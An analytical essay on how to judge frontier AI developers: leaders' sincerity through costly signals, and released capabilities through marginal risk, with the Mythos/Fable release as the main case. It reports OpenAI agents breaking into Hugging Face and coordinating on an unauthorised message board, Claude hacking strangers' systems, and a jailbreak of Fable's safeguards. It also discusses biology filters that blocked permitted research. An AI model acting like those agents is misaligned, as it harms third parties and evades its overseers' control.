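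A zero there means that the researchers found no public evidence of the promised protection. The weights may still be protected, since a company with good security has some reason to keep the details to itself. The promises were also narrower than they sounded. The first seven companies, which included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, made theirs only for models more powerful overall than the industry's frontier at the time, so a developer a little behind the leader could release a model without being strictly bound. xAI, DeepSeek and Alibaba never signed, so Wang and colleagues had no promises from them to grade.

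## Can outsiders tell what the leaders intend?

People who know this record well still draw opposite conclusions from it about the leaders' aims. Eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei put off a training run for six weeks. He may have feared what the next model could do or wanted to quiet his critics, and either explanation fits what outsiders can see.

One response is to stop guessing at leaders' intentions and judge developers by the capabilities they release. A leader's intentions are private, can change without notice, and don't bind a successor. If Altman had not returned five days after OpenAI's board dismissed him in 2023, someone with different aims would have inherited every model the company had trained. Outsiders can test a released model's capabilities, and those capabilities last, more or less forever if the weights are open.

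Governments have reasoned like this about each other for more than a century. In 1907 Eyre Crowe of the British Foreign Office wrote a memorandum on whether Germany was scheming to dominate Europe or merely growing without much of a plan. He concluded that Britain didn't have to decide, because German dominance would be equally dangerous either way. In 1958 the political scientist J. David Singer defined perceived threat as estimated capability times estimated intent. Under this formula, a heavily armed state with no hostile intent is no threat. Britain doesn't fear French nuclear missiles, for example. So anyone who judges by capability alone has to explain why they are ignoring intent, and the usual explanation is that nobody can estimate it well enough.

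### How states read each other

Robert Jervis, in *Perception and Misperception in International Politics* (1976), explained why governments misjudge each other's intentions. Officials fit new information to what they already believe about the other side, so the same move can seem to confirm opposite theories. If they expect aggression, they take an offer of talks as a trick. They also overestimate how much of the other side's behavior is planned, when many of its actions are blunders or compromises between departments. They explain their own weapons as a response to circumstances but attribute the other side's to its character.

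In *The Inscrutable Intentions of Great Powers* (2014/15), Sebastian Rosato concluded that great powers can hardly ever be confident that another means them no harm. Governments have no direct access to what foreign leaders are thinking, he argued, so they have to infer it from what those leaders say, what kind of state they run and what they do. But leaders with hostile plans have reason to lie about them, most weapons can be used to attack as well as defend, and an aggressor that is still weak has reason to behave well. Even a government that reads today's intentions correctly can't know what they will be in ten years.

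Leaders judge their adversaries' intentions anyway. Keren Yarhi-Milo's *Knowing the Adversary* (2014) uses archives to examine how Britain assessed Nazi Germany and how the Carter and Reagan administrations assessed the Soviet Union. Presidents and prime ministers relied on their own theories and on vivid personal impressions, especially from meeting their opponents. Intelligence services relied mostly on military capabilities. Both methods failed at times. After first meeting Hitler, Neville Chamberlain thought him "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Ronald Reagan came to trust Mikhail Gorbachev after several summits and was right, while American analysts who kept counting Soviet weapons were slow to notice that Soviet policy had changed.

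Rosato also sets a high standard. A government can be far from confident and still have good reason to think one intention more likely than another.

Much of this also applies to AI companies. Outsiders cannot know for certain what a chief executive intends, and a company that is behind may look more careful than it will be once it is ahead. But companies are easier to investigate than states in one respect, because governments can subpoena a company's documents and question its executives under oath, which nobody can do to a great power. Some employees also speak out after they leave.

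AI capabilities are harder to observe than military ones. Satellites can count missile silos but can't detect a model that a company uses only internally, and even the developer's own tests often fail to establish what a model can do.

Singer's formula also fails for AI models. A missile does nothing until its owner fires it, but a model can do harm because a customer misuses it, a thief copies it, or it acts in ways that nobody wanted, as OpenAI's agents did when they broke into Hugging Face. A developer with no hostile intent can therefore still be a serious threat. Almost nobody alleges that the AI leaders wish anyone harm, but people disagree about how much the leaders care about preventing it, and in particular whether they would give up a lot of money, or their place in the race, to keep a dangerous model from doing damage. Below, a "sincere" leader means one who would.

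### Cheap talk and costly signals

Economists call a statement cheap talk if the speaker loses nothing by making it, whether or not it is true. Cheap talk can be informative when speaker and listener want the same thing. For example, two people trying to pass each other in a corridor have no reason to lie about which way they will step. But an AI leader who wants customers, recruits and friendly regulators will profess concern for safety whether or not she feels it. Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will* that Amodei accused rival AI leaders in November of "vibes-based" positioning, but accusing a competitor of cheap talk is also cheap talk.

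A costly signal is an action that shows something about an agent's aims because an agent with other aims would not find it worth the cost. The cost has to be high compared with what the agent gains by being believed. Suppose a reputation for caution is worth $2 billion to a company in sales and recruits, and delaying a model costs $3 billion. A company that only wants money won't delay, but one that values the added safety at more than $1 billion will. If the reputation is worth $5 billion, both companies will delay, and outsiders learn nothing about their aims from the delay. This is a serious problem with the largest AI companies, because the more they have to gain from being trusted, the more they can sacrifice for profit alone.

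In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests* (1997), James Fearon distinguished two ways leaders can signal their intentions credibly. They can sink costs by spending resources at once, whatever happens afterwards, as when a government moves troops to a border. Or they can tie their hands by ensuring that they will be worse off if they back down, as when a president makes a public threat and expects voters to punish him for failing to carry it out. In Fearon's model, leaders do better on average by tying their hands, though at a greater risk of war.

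When an AI company holds back a finished model, it gives up sales that it never recovers. A published promise to pause constrains the company only if somebody will punish it for breaking the promise. Anthropic dropped such a promise in February, and investors still bought its shares in November. A law is a much stronger constraint because courts enforce it. The binding rules that Amodei has proposed would seriously constrain Anthropic if Congress passed them, but he loses only some goodwill in Washington and little else by proposing them.

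Observers can use Bayes' rule to work out how much a costly signal should change their minds. Suppose a regulator thinks there is a 40% chance that Marta Quill, the invented chief executive of Tern, is sincere. Quill then holds back a profitable model for four months. The regulator estimates that 60% of sincere leaders in her position would do so, and 15% of insincere ones, who might fear lawsuits or want the publicity. Of 100 leaders like Quill, 40 are sincere, and 24 of those delay. The other 60 are insincere, and nine of those delay. So 24 of the 33 who delay are sincere, and the regulator should now be about 73% confident that Quill is sincere.

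The size of the regulator's update depends on the ratio of 60% to 15%. Sincere leaders are four times as likely to delay, so the odds that Quill is sincere rise from 2:3 to 8:3. A speech about safety, which perhaps 95% of sincere leaders and 90% of insincere ones would give, would move the regulator only from 40% to 41%. If it turned out that ministers had pressured Quill to delay, so that 40% of insincere leaders would also have done so, the regulator's confidence would rise only to 50%.

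### Calvin's nine items and Amodei's nine

Nathan Calvin is chief strategy officer at Encode AI, an advocacy group. He does not favor OpenAI, Anthropic's main competitor, which had a sheriff's deputy deliver a subpoena to his home while he was campaigning for SB 53, California's AI safety law. His quarrel with Anthropic in October 2026 began with a leaked draft of a federal AI bill. On October 19 he wrote that the company was "still not really engaging with the heart" of the matter, according to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026). Amodei replied two days later with a list of nine costly decisions.

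Mowshowitz gives both lists in full. The table sorts their items by how much more likely a sincere leader is to do each one than an insincere leader, or the reverse. The gradings are rough and open to argument.

| Act | Whose list | What it suggests about sincerity |
|---|---|---|
| Holding back Mythos from February to June | Amodei | Fairly strong evidence for |
| Very strict biological safeguards | Amodei | Fairly strong evidence for |
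| Clash with the Pentagon over limits on use | Amodei | Strong evidence of principle, less of care about catastrophe |
| Support for export controls; no sales to Chinese-controlled firms | Amodei | Moderate evidence for |
| Support for SB 53 | Amodei | Moderate evidence for |
| Giving 5% of stock to a public benefit fund | Amodei | Weak evidence for |
| Long reports on models and their risks | Amodei | Weak evidence for |
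| The essay *Policy on the AI Exponential* | Amodei | Almost none |
| In-house chip team; $500 billion of computing deals; Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks; heavy spending on automated research | Calvin | Almost none |
| The comment "you can't do safety from second place" | Calvin | Almost none |
| Weaker scaling policy; compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use | Calvin | Weak evidence against |
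| Letter to Congress playing down Claude's hacking | Calvin | Moderate evidence against |
| Draft federal bill | Calvin | Fairly strong evidence against |

Calvin's first four items, which the table puts in one row, give outsiders very weak evidence of sincerity. A chief executive would do all four whether they only wanted to win or believed in the race to the top. The items are better evidence of how dangerous the strategy is. Amodei says they predate his call for a slower pace. If so, what Anthropic does with that computing power from now on will be more informative.

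The delay to Mythos is a much better signal of intent. Anthropic had models of this class in February, but until June it let only a small group of partners working on cyber defence use them while it built stronger safeguards. Amodei wrote that this "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". Anthropic said in October that a Chinese model, GLM-5.3, nearly matched Mythos at exploiting software flaws, so the lead was real and short. But an insincere company might also have waited. Platformer's *Sam Altman’s second thoughts* mentions that the Vice President and the Treasury Secretary reportedly questioned Amodei and other chief executives about the security of their models before the Mythos release. Any company would also have had to answer for a model that helped thieves break into a bank.

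Anthropic's biological safeguards continue to put the company at a disadvantage. Amodei says that biologists joke about how strict they are and that rivals sometimes use them in sales pitches. Anthropic could loosen them gradually and few outsiders would notice, so keeping them is better evidence of its leaders' intentions than a single well-publicised sacrifice would be.

Anthropic lost the goodwill of a powerful customer in February 2026, when it fought with the Pentagon over its red lines on how the government could use Claude. Domestic surveillance was among the company's concerns. Platformer argued that if Anthropic gave in to Pete Hegseth, who runs the Pentagon, no law would stop the department from building the systems that Anthropic was founded to prevent. Standing firm shows that Anthropic's leaders will accept a loss to keep a principle. But this principle concerned what a customer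 does with a model that works as intended, and leaders could hold it firmly while being careless about models that malfunction.

Self-interest could explain Amodei's support for export controls, since they handicap Chinese competitors. OpenAI has the same competitors, though, and Mowshowitz notes that it has stopped supporting the controls. A rival's behavior gives a rough idea of what a company would do for money alone.

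The draft bill counts against Anthropic more than anything else on Calvin's list, because the company did not write it for the public. Anthropic shared it with a few congressional offices, and Politico published it on 16 October. People manage their image most carefully when they expect an audience, so what they do in private is usually better evidence of their intentions. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged the draft much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a bill from two members of the House, and thought it would arguably make a dangerous release harder to stop than it is now. Anthropic had long justified leading on AI by the influence this would give it in Washington, as he also pointed out, and with this draft it was using that influence.

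Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied that the draft put the company's published proposals into legal language and took its risk threshold from California law. He said that Amodei's ideas about pacing were too new to include, and that some members of Congress were reluctant to pass a bill that didn't limit regulation at some level. Mowshowitz (2026) was not persuaded, as he explained in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would make officials ask a court to block a dangerous model, but he thinks they need to stop it first and argue afterwards, because some mistakes with frontier AI cannot be undone. It looked to him as if Anthropic was putting its business first.

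Cimino has a point, since organisations that want a law often circulate a compromise. Still, a leader who had said publicly in September that the danger was growing fast would probably have started with a stronger draft. Anthropic has since said that it will revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*). Both a sincere company correcting a mistake and an insincere one responding to a leak would do that.

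The letter to Congress is a similar case. After Claude had hacked into strangers' systems, Anthropic told lawmakers that a "misconfiguration" explained the incidents better than misaligned goals did. It later walked the letter back. Anthropic regularly warns about misaligned AI, but it had played down the problem in its own AI. Someone may also have written a bad letter in a hurry. Jervis's warning about imagined plans applies to companies too, and Amodei himself observed that one could suggest an ulterior motive for every decision on his list.

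Multiplying the ratios for all eighteen items would be misleading, because each man picked his nine from hundreds of decisions to make a case, and items on the same list may have a common cause. For example, if Anthropic's researchers would resign from a careless company, that alone could explain the filters, the reports and the delay, which would then be closer to one piece of evidence than to three. A private act can also offset much of the evidence from a public one. Suppose the regulator who had reached 73% confidence in Quill's sincerity found a leaked bill of a kind that 20% of sincere leaders and 50% of insincere ones would write. Her confidence would fall to 52%.

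Even so, Amodei's list is probably better evidence than Calvin's, mainly because so much of Calvin's list covers things that any frontier developer does. But Amodei's phrase "far outweigh" seems too strong, given that the draft bill is evidence for the other side.

His competitors have sent costly signals as well. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models, the same kind of sacrifice as the Mythos delay. In September, Altman said OpenAI would not go public this year because safety concerns made it an "ill-advised moment", Fortune reported. That is weaker evidence, since companies delay share sales for many reasons. DeepSeek's free models show that its founder means what he says about openness, but they don't show whether he would hold back a dangerous model.

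### Warnings that came before the companies

Some critics go further than Calvin and say that the leaders don't believe their own warnings. On this view, the leaders talk about extinction to make their products sound powerful, to distract people from present harms, or to get governments to shut out smaller competitors. Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, calls all of these stories "clearly false".

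Some experts who have nothing to sell think AI could be catastrophic. Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 1,580 AI researchers in 2024, most of them academics, and over half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Former employees have said the same despite the financial risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI that year and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares.

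Alexander's second argument is that Amodei was already discussing the risk that superintelligence would destroy humanity in October 2013, when he had no job in the technology industry. His debate with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky and others fills 62 pages. In 2017, while working at OpenAI, he said on a podcast that he was afraid of an "arms race" in which companies would let safety slide. The same year he hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who suggested to OpenAI's executives that laboratories might form a coalition to avoid such a race. Hedley recalled that Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, kept returning to how the company could raise more money and win.

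The 2013 warning is strong evidence that Amodei believes what he says, because hardly anyone would have invented it to raise the price of shares that went on sale in 2026.

Believing in the danger is only part of being sincere, though. Musk spoke of "summoning the demon" in 2014, long before he founded xAI. Altman wrote in 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity", and helped to found OpenAI that December. All three men gave early warnings, but their companies' grades in this summer's AI Safety Index range from the highest awarded to a fail, so an early warning is evidently a poor guide to how carefully someone will behave later.

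In September, the Associated Press asked what the leaders stood to gain by sounding the alarm when they did (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). Experts, analysts and former government evaluators said the companies seemed to want public favour and a chance to set the terms of their own oversight, just before the midterm elections and some very large share sales. Sarah Shoker, a former head of OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of existential risk distracts from existing dangers, such as military AI that is killing people now. Anthropic responded that it had been calling for regulation for several years, and OpenAI pointed to its pause in training.

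Alexander and the Associated Press could both be right. A man may believe for thirteen years that AI could kill everyone and still consider the share price when deciding when and to whom to say so. Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, complains about an interview in September in which Anderson Cooper asked Amodei whether he earnestly believed that AI could kill all humans. By Soares's account, Amodei changed the subject to an employee who had resigned, and came closest to answering when he said that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Such evasions are a reason to distrust how a leader presents the danger in public, but they are weak evidence that he has stopped believing in it.

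### What colleagues made of Sam Altman

People who have worked beside a leader for years know things that no outsider can infer from a list. In April 2026 the New Yorker published an investigation of Altman by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. *Sam Altman with Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz* (Klonick, Farrow and Marantz, 2026) discusses the 16,000-word article, which covers how he sells OpenAI's products to investors, regulators and world leaders. The article drew on memos about Altman compiled by OpenAI staff, including Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei. The reporters described the memos as "an accumulation of alleged deceptions and manipulations", according to Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026). Some board members took them as proof that Altman could not be trusted with humanity's future.

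Sutskever and Amodei both later founded competitors, which is a reason to treat their memos with caution. But they compiled the memos while they were at OpenAI, and Alexander's argument about dates supports them here, as it supports Amodei elsewhere. Even so, Altman's colleagues disagreed about him. When the board dismissed him in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave unless he came back, though many of them also had a lot of money at stake.

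Altman replied a few days after the article appeared, in a blog post written after a man threw a Molotov cocktail at his house. He published a family photograph, hoping to dissuade the next attacker, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. He called the article "incendiary" and thought he had underestimated the power of words. TechRadar's *Sam Altman’s weekend* also quotes him admitting that he was "conflict averse", had handled the dispute with the old board badly, and was "a flawed person".

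Drawing on a book by the journalist Kevin Roose, VandeHei (2026) reports in *How to think about the AI gods* that countless former colleagues say Altman tells different people different things. Conflict aversion could explain part of this, since someone who hates disappointing people may do it without any plan to deceive. The effect on his listeners is much the same, because even those closest to him can't rely on what he says.

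Altman wrote in the same post that the democratic process must remain more powerful than companies. Platformer, whose columnist discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, contrasted this with OpenAI's lobbying. OpenAI opposed SB 1047, an earlier California safety bill that the governor vetoed, and worked to weaken the European Union's AI Act. It also backed an Illinois bill that would protect it from liability for serious harms if it published safety reports and had not caused the harm recklessly or intentionally. Lobbying for a liability shield is at least as strong evidence of leaders' intentions as Anthropic's draft bill, and it supports the same conclusion.

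VandeHei reduces each of the three best-known leaders to a type. In his account, Amodei sees himself as building the bomb and having to finish before reckless people do, Altman is a seller whose purpose is unclear, and Hassabis is a scientist forced into a race he didn't want. Chamberlain and Reagan relied on similar impressions, but they had met the men they were judging, whereas VandeHei's readers get their impressions from his summary of Roose.

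### If the leaders are sincere

The case for checks on frontier AI developers doesn't depend on who is right about their leaders' intentions. Karpf grants that Amodei's concern is genuine, but still thinks people should take his writing "just seriously enough to stop entrusting him with so much power". He argues that if AI is as dangerous as Amodei says, no private citizen should decide how fast to build it. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *Sam Altman, unconstrained by the truth*, distrusts Altman but reaches nearly the same conclusion. He asks whether anyone would want Altman to decide alone on releasing a model that could enable a massive bioweapon attack, and he wants outside review.

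Sincerity matters when assigning blame, because a leader who misjudges a risk she was honestly trying to reduce is less at fault than one who never cared. It also matters for the many decisions that outside evaluators will never see. But sincere people can be wrong about whether their safeguards work, and they can lose control of what they build.

VandeHei writes that Amodei used to give every new Anthropic employee a copy of *The Making of the Atomic Bomb* and has compared himself to Leo Szilard, one of the physicists in it. Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction and urged his colleagues to keep it secret. Then, fearing that Germany would build a bomb first, he drafted the letter to President Roosevelt that led to the Manhattan Project. He was clearly sincere. Germany surrendered in May 1945 without a bomb, and in July Szilard, who by then had no control over the decision, petitioned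 President Truman not to use the American bomb on Japan until Japan had been offered terms and refused them.

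## Are released capabilities a fair measure of what a company does to the world?

The main reason for judging frontier developers by the capabilities they release is that their intentions have little effect on how people use a model once it is out. Mark Zuckerberg's reasons for publishing Meta's Llama models make no difference to a fraudster who runs one on a laptop. Similarly, Szilard's good intentions had no effect on how the United States used the atomic bomb once it existed.

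Capabilities are also easier to check than aims. A government laboratory, a competitor and a member of the public can all give a released model the same task and see whether it succeeds, without having to decide whether the developer's leaders are honest. Once the weights are public, the company can't withdraw the model's capabilities, even if it didn't choose to make the weights public. Meta tried to limit its first LLaMA model to approved researchers in 2023, but the weights leaked within about a week.

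Released capabilities are an imperfect measure because the same capability does very different amounts of harm depending on who has it, which safeguards apply, and what people could already do without it.

### What a release adds

A model that gives accurate facts about a dangerous virus may add little risk if the same facts are on Wikipedia. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) therefore proposed that analysts estimate marginal risk, the risk a release adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. Analysts first name the threat and the people who would carry it out, then work out how much of that harm already happens and how society defends against it. Next, they look for evidence that open models make the harm worse, ask how easily defenders could respond, and write down their assumptions.

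Kapoor and his 24 co-authors, a few of whom worked for companies that publish open models, checked seven earlier studies of misuse and found six of them incomplete by this standard. They also applied the method themselves and judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since they knew of no criminals who had used open models successfully and defenders had the same tools. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because people were already making many such images with models that run on a phone.

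The paper's method has held up better than its findings, which were about early 2024. The finding on software rested on the stated assumptions that defenders would keep better access to the best tools and invest in using them, and that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attack and defence. Anthropic's Mythos model has made the last assumption look doubtful. The paper also cited two studies in which language models gave people little help with biological attacks beyond what the internet offers, but Anthropic now thinks its models could give significant help.

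OpenAI used a version of this test in August 2025, before publishing the weights of gpt-oss. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) retrained the model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and hacking. The retrained model was still weaker in these areas than o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company rated below its "High" risk level. It was perhaps slightly better at biology than other open models. OpenAI took these results as a reason to release the weights. The test was sensible because it measured what a determined outsider could turn the weights into, not just how the model behaves as released.

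But the answer depends on what a release is compared with. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) asks whether the baseline should include a company's own earlier models or only its competitors'. If companies also count the models they expect from competitors, each may behave recklessly because it assumes the others will. The paper also warns against stating added risk as a percentage, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

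A moving baseline causes a worse problem. Suppose each new model makes a certain attack 10% more likely than the last one did. No single release adds much, but after ten releases the attack is about 2.6 times as likely as at the start. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls this a slippery slope, especially for open weights, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) compares it to boiling a frog. Developers also have an interest in choosing the comparison that makes their models look safest. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) marks down Google DeepMind's framework because the framework formally lets the company justify a release by how little risk it adds relative to competitors.

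A comparison on release day is also insufficient, because a model's risks can change afterward. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) uses DeepSeek's R1 as its example. If users can bypass a model's safeguards with prompts, better reasoning makes misuse more practical, and later retraining can weaken the safeguards further. The framework recommends setting explicit triggers for re-evaluating a model.

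### The same model, restricted and open

Tern, the invented company whose model finds flaws in hospital software, can show how much the manner of release matters. Suppose hospital software contains 1,000 serious flaws that nobody knows about. If Tern doesn't release its model, attackers with existing tools will find and use 5% of them, or 50, in the next six months.

Now suppose Tern lends the model only to the 40 companies that write most hospital software, and they fix 400 flaws. The attackers gain nothing, so they use 5% of the remaining 600. If Tern publishes the weights instead, smaller software makers and independent researchers join in, and together they fix 500. But the attackers also get the model, strip out its safeguards, and find 40% of the remaining 500.

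| Tern's decision | Flaws fixed | Flaws left | Share attackers find | Flaws attackers use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No release | 0 | 1,000 | 5% | 50 |
| Restricted release | 400 | 600 | 5% | 30 |
| Open weights | 500 | 500 | 40% | 200 |

The two releases rate the same on capability alone, because they are the same model. Yet compared with no release, the restricted release prevents 20 attacks on hospitals and the open release adds 150. The marginal risk of opening the weights is therefore 150 attacks if the baseline is no release and 170 if it is a restricted release. Kapoor and colleagues allow either baseline, but the analyst has to say which she is using.

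The result depends heavily on how quickly software makers fix flaws. If an open release led them to repair 900 flaws, attackers would use only 40, fewer than if Tern had released nothing. If another company had already published an equally good model, Tern's weights would barely help attackers or software makers.

### From Mythos to Fable

Anthropic faced a real version of Tern's decision in 2026. It had Mythos-class models in February. On 7 April it announced that it would not make the first of them, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. Instead it gave access to 11 launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 other organisations that maintain important software. It promised them up to $100 million of free use.

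Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), said the model could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled humans, and had found serious ones in every major operating system and web browser, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, a system known for its security. Anthropic expected other developers to have similar models soon and thought they might be less careful with them, so it wanted to give defenders a head start. In later testing, the model needed only 31 minutes to write an attack on a Windows flaw that was already public, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). That is worrying because users often take weeks to install a fix after a company announces it.

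On 2 June Anthropic added about 150 organisations to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. It wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that general release would need highly robust safeguards, which it and apparently every other developer had "yet to develop". One week later it released Claude Fable 5 to the public and called the model's safeguards "robust enough for a general release".

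Those two statements are hard to reconcile. Anthropic had doubled the number of staff working on safeguards in the month before launch, so it may have finished the work in time. It also made up for imprecise filters by making them very broad. But seven days before the launch, the company had said it lacked the necessary safeguards, so it's understandable if people suspect that the launch date took priority.

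Fable 5 and Mythos 5 were two products built on the same underlying model. Vetted partners got Mythos 5, with its hacking safeguards lifted, and everyone else got Fable 5. In Fable 5, smaller AI systems called classifiers screen for requests about hacking, biology and chemistry and pass them to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic estimated would happen in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside hackers found no universal jailbreak, a trick that unlocks a whole class of forbidden behaviour, in more than 1,000 hours of trying, but the UK's AI Security Institute made some progress towards one in a short test. Semafor asked whether the safeguards would withstand the attention that Anthropic's warnings had attracted.

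Within three days, on 12 June, the US government barred foreign nationals from using either model, after learning that Amazon researchers had got round some of Fable's safeguards. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company objected that the order contained no specific evidence and that a narrow jailbreak was no reason to recall a product.

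Anthropic defended itself with an argument about marginal risk. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws when given the same tasks, and that every model the company tested could write the one piece of attack code in Amazon's report. If so, the jailbreak had given attackers nothing new. Anthropic nevertheless trained a classifier that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also blocks more harmless requests. The government lifted its controls, and Fable returned on 1 July. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, calls this the start of a fragile truce.

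The government may well have overreacted. But the model was still on computers that Anthropic controlled, so the mistake, if it was one, could be undone after 19 days. Nobody could have suspended Fable or given it a better classifier if Anthropic had published the weights.

### Did the head start help defenders?

The partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) update of 22 May. Mozilla fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

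Open-source software, which volunteers often maintain, did less well. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects and found 23,019 possible flaws. Reviewers, mostly from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of those that the model had rated serious. About 91% were real, but only 62% were serious. By then Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to maintainers, who had fixed 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down.

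In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) called the project "a fantastic PR move", complained that almost nobody had patched anything, and said Anthropic was asking people to trust it without releasing the details. He also denied that Mythos was better than other models at finding flaws. That seems wrong, since the AI Security Institute found that Mythos was the first model to complete both of the institute's simulated multi-stage attacks. Anthropic had a decent reason to withhold details, because publishing an unfixed flaw helps attackers. It expected many more fixes before the usual 90-day private disclosure period ended.

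Schneier's complaint about patching has held up better. Nearly five months into the project, Garrity (2026) examined Anthropic's ledger of findings in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*. The total had reached 26,153 findings, but the ledger listed only 202 as fixed. Anthropic's dashboard listed 421 as fixed, which Garrity could not reconcile with the ledger. Among the flaws that both Claude and the software's maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way. Somebody had already fixed 18 of the flaws before Anthropic reported them.

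Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells information about software flaws, so he has some commercial interest in the subject. His figure of 0.8% for the share of findings fixed is a bit unfair, because it counts all the findings, many of which nobody has checked yet. The ledger also appears to leave out the flaws that partners such as Mozilla fixed in their own code. But he is right that finding flaws isn't the same as making software safer.

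The head start probably did some good, and most of the benefit went to large organisations with engineers to spare. The head start was also short. In June Anthropic expected many competitors to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months, and China's GLM-5.3 had nearly caught up by October. Withholding the model also kept it from many defenders. About 200 organisations had access by early June, while Anthropic thought hundreds of thousands of organisations and individuals would likely need it.

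### What strict safeguards cost

Counting only dangerous capabilities gives a developer full credit for withholding a model and ignores the good the model would have done. Biologists have the clearest grievance, because Fable 5 came with filters that sent almost every biology question to a weaker model, whether the question came from a virologist or from a patient trying to understand a blood test.

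Outside scientists without access to Mythos 5 were missing something valuable, if Anthropic's own results are a guide. Anthropic said its protein designers had used the model to speed up parts of drug design about tenfold. Nine of the 14 proteins they targeted yielded strong drug candidates. The model also proposed a new mechanism for a bacterial protein, and an independent laboratory later corroborated it. Every month without access to such a model presumably delays some treatment, although nobody can identify which treatment or which patients.

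*Anthropic, Please Don't Ruin Bio* (2026), an essay by an anonymous biologist, accuses Anthropic of spreading fear based on poor research. The biologist argues that all technology can do both good and harm, so Anthropic should have to show that the balance is unusually bad for AI in biology. The biologist also fears that the government will treat biology as it treated Fable, by answering a company's call for regulation with blunt restrictions.

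Anthropic replied to such complaints in *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (7 August 2026). In the company's tests, Fable could outperform experts on some complex tasks and give a malicious user help unavailable anywhere else. Anthropic also found it hard to tell good uses from bad ones. Vaccine makers may have to grow the germ they want to protect people against, and The Next Web's *Access versus catastrophe* repeats the company's example of captopril, a blood-pressure drug developed from snake venom. Waiting for precise filters would have delayed Fable's release by weeks or months for everyone, not just biologists.

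Anthropic has already blocked users whom it suspected of research relevant to biological weapons, according to Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research*. Some had disguised the purpose of their work, which is hard to detect when each request looks legitimate by itself.

The biologist's demand for proof is reasonable up to a point, but a company can't publish a full demonstration that its model helps people make weapons. A filter that is too loose might also contribute to an epidemic, which would be worse than the research delays caused by one that is too strict. The complaint is much stronger for everyday questions. The August update reduced biology fallbacks by about 85%, so Anthropic itself later judged that most of what it had been blocking was safe to answer. The public version still blocked professional work in virology, toxicology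 and molecular design. Anthropic has since begun verifying life scientists so that it can give them looser filters.

Under this arrangement, a private company decides which scientists may use a powerful tool. Kapoor and colleagues count this against closed models. Open weights let many people decide what a model should do. They also help outsiders study its safety, keep sensitive data on their own computers and compete with the largest developers. Critics of open weights often leave out these benefits.

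A restriction can also serve the company that imposes it. Anthropic limited Fable's help with building other frontier models and at first hid this from users. The company said it wanted to avoid accelerating AI development, but critics suspected it of trying not to help competitors, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. After the complaints, Anthropic made the limits visible and told Fortune (2026) that it had "made the wrong tradeoff". Giving companies credit for every capability they withhold would also reward them for shutting out rivals.

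### Harm without a release

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation and continued the attack for several days. They coordinated on an unauthorised message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). OpenAI had not released the models responsible, so judging the company by its releases that month would have missed the harm to Hugging Face, which had never agreed to take part in the test.

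The incident also weakens the argument that capabilities are easy to observe. Outsiders know how the agents behaved largely because OpenAI let some investigators in, whereas they could have examined a released model without the company's permission. For *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) worked on OpenAI's premises for a total of six days, and the company had the right to redact their report. They say the redactions removed nothing important to their conclusions, apart from what they note in the text.

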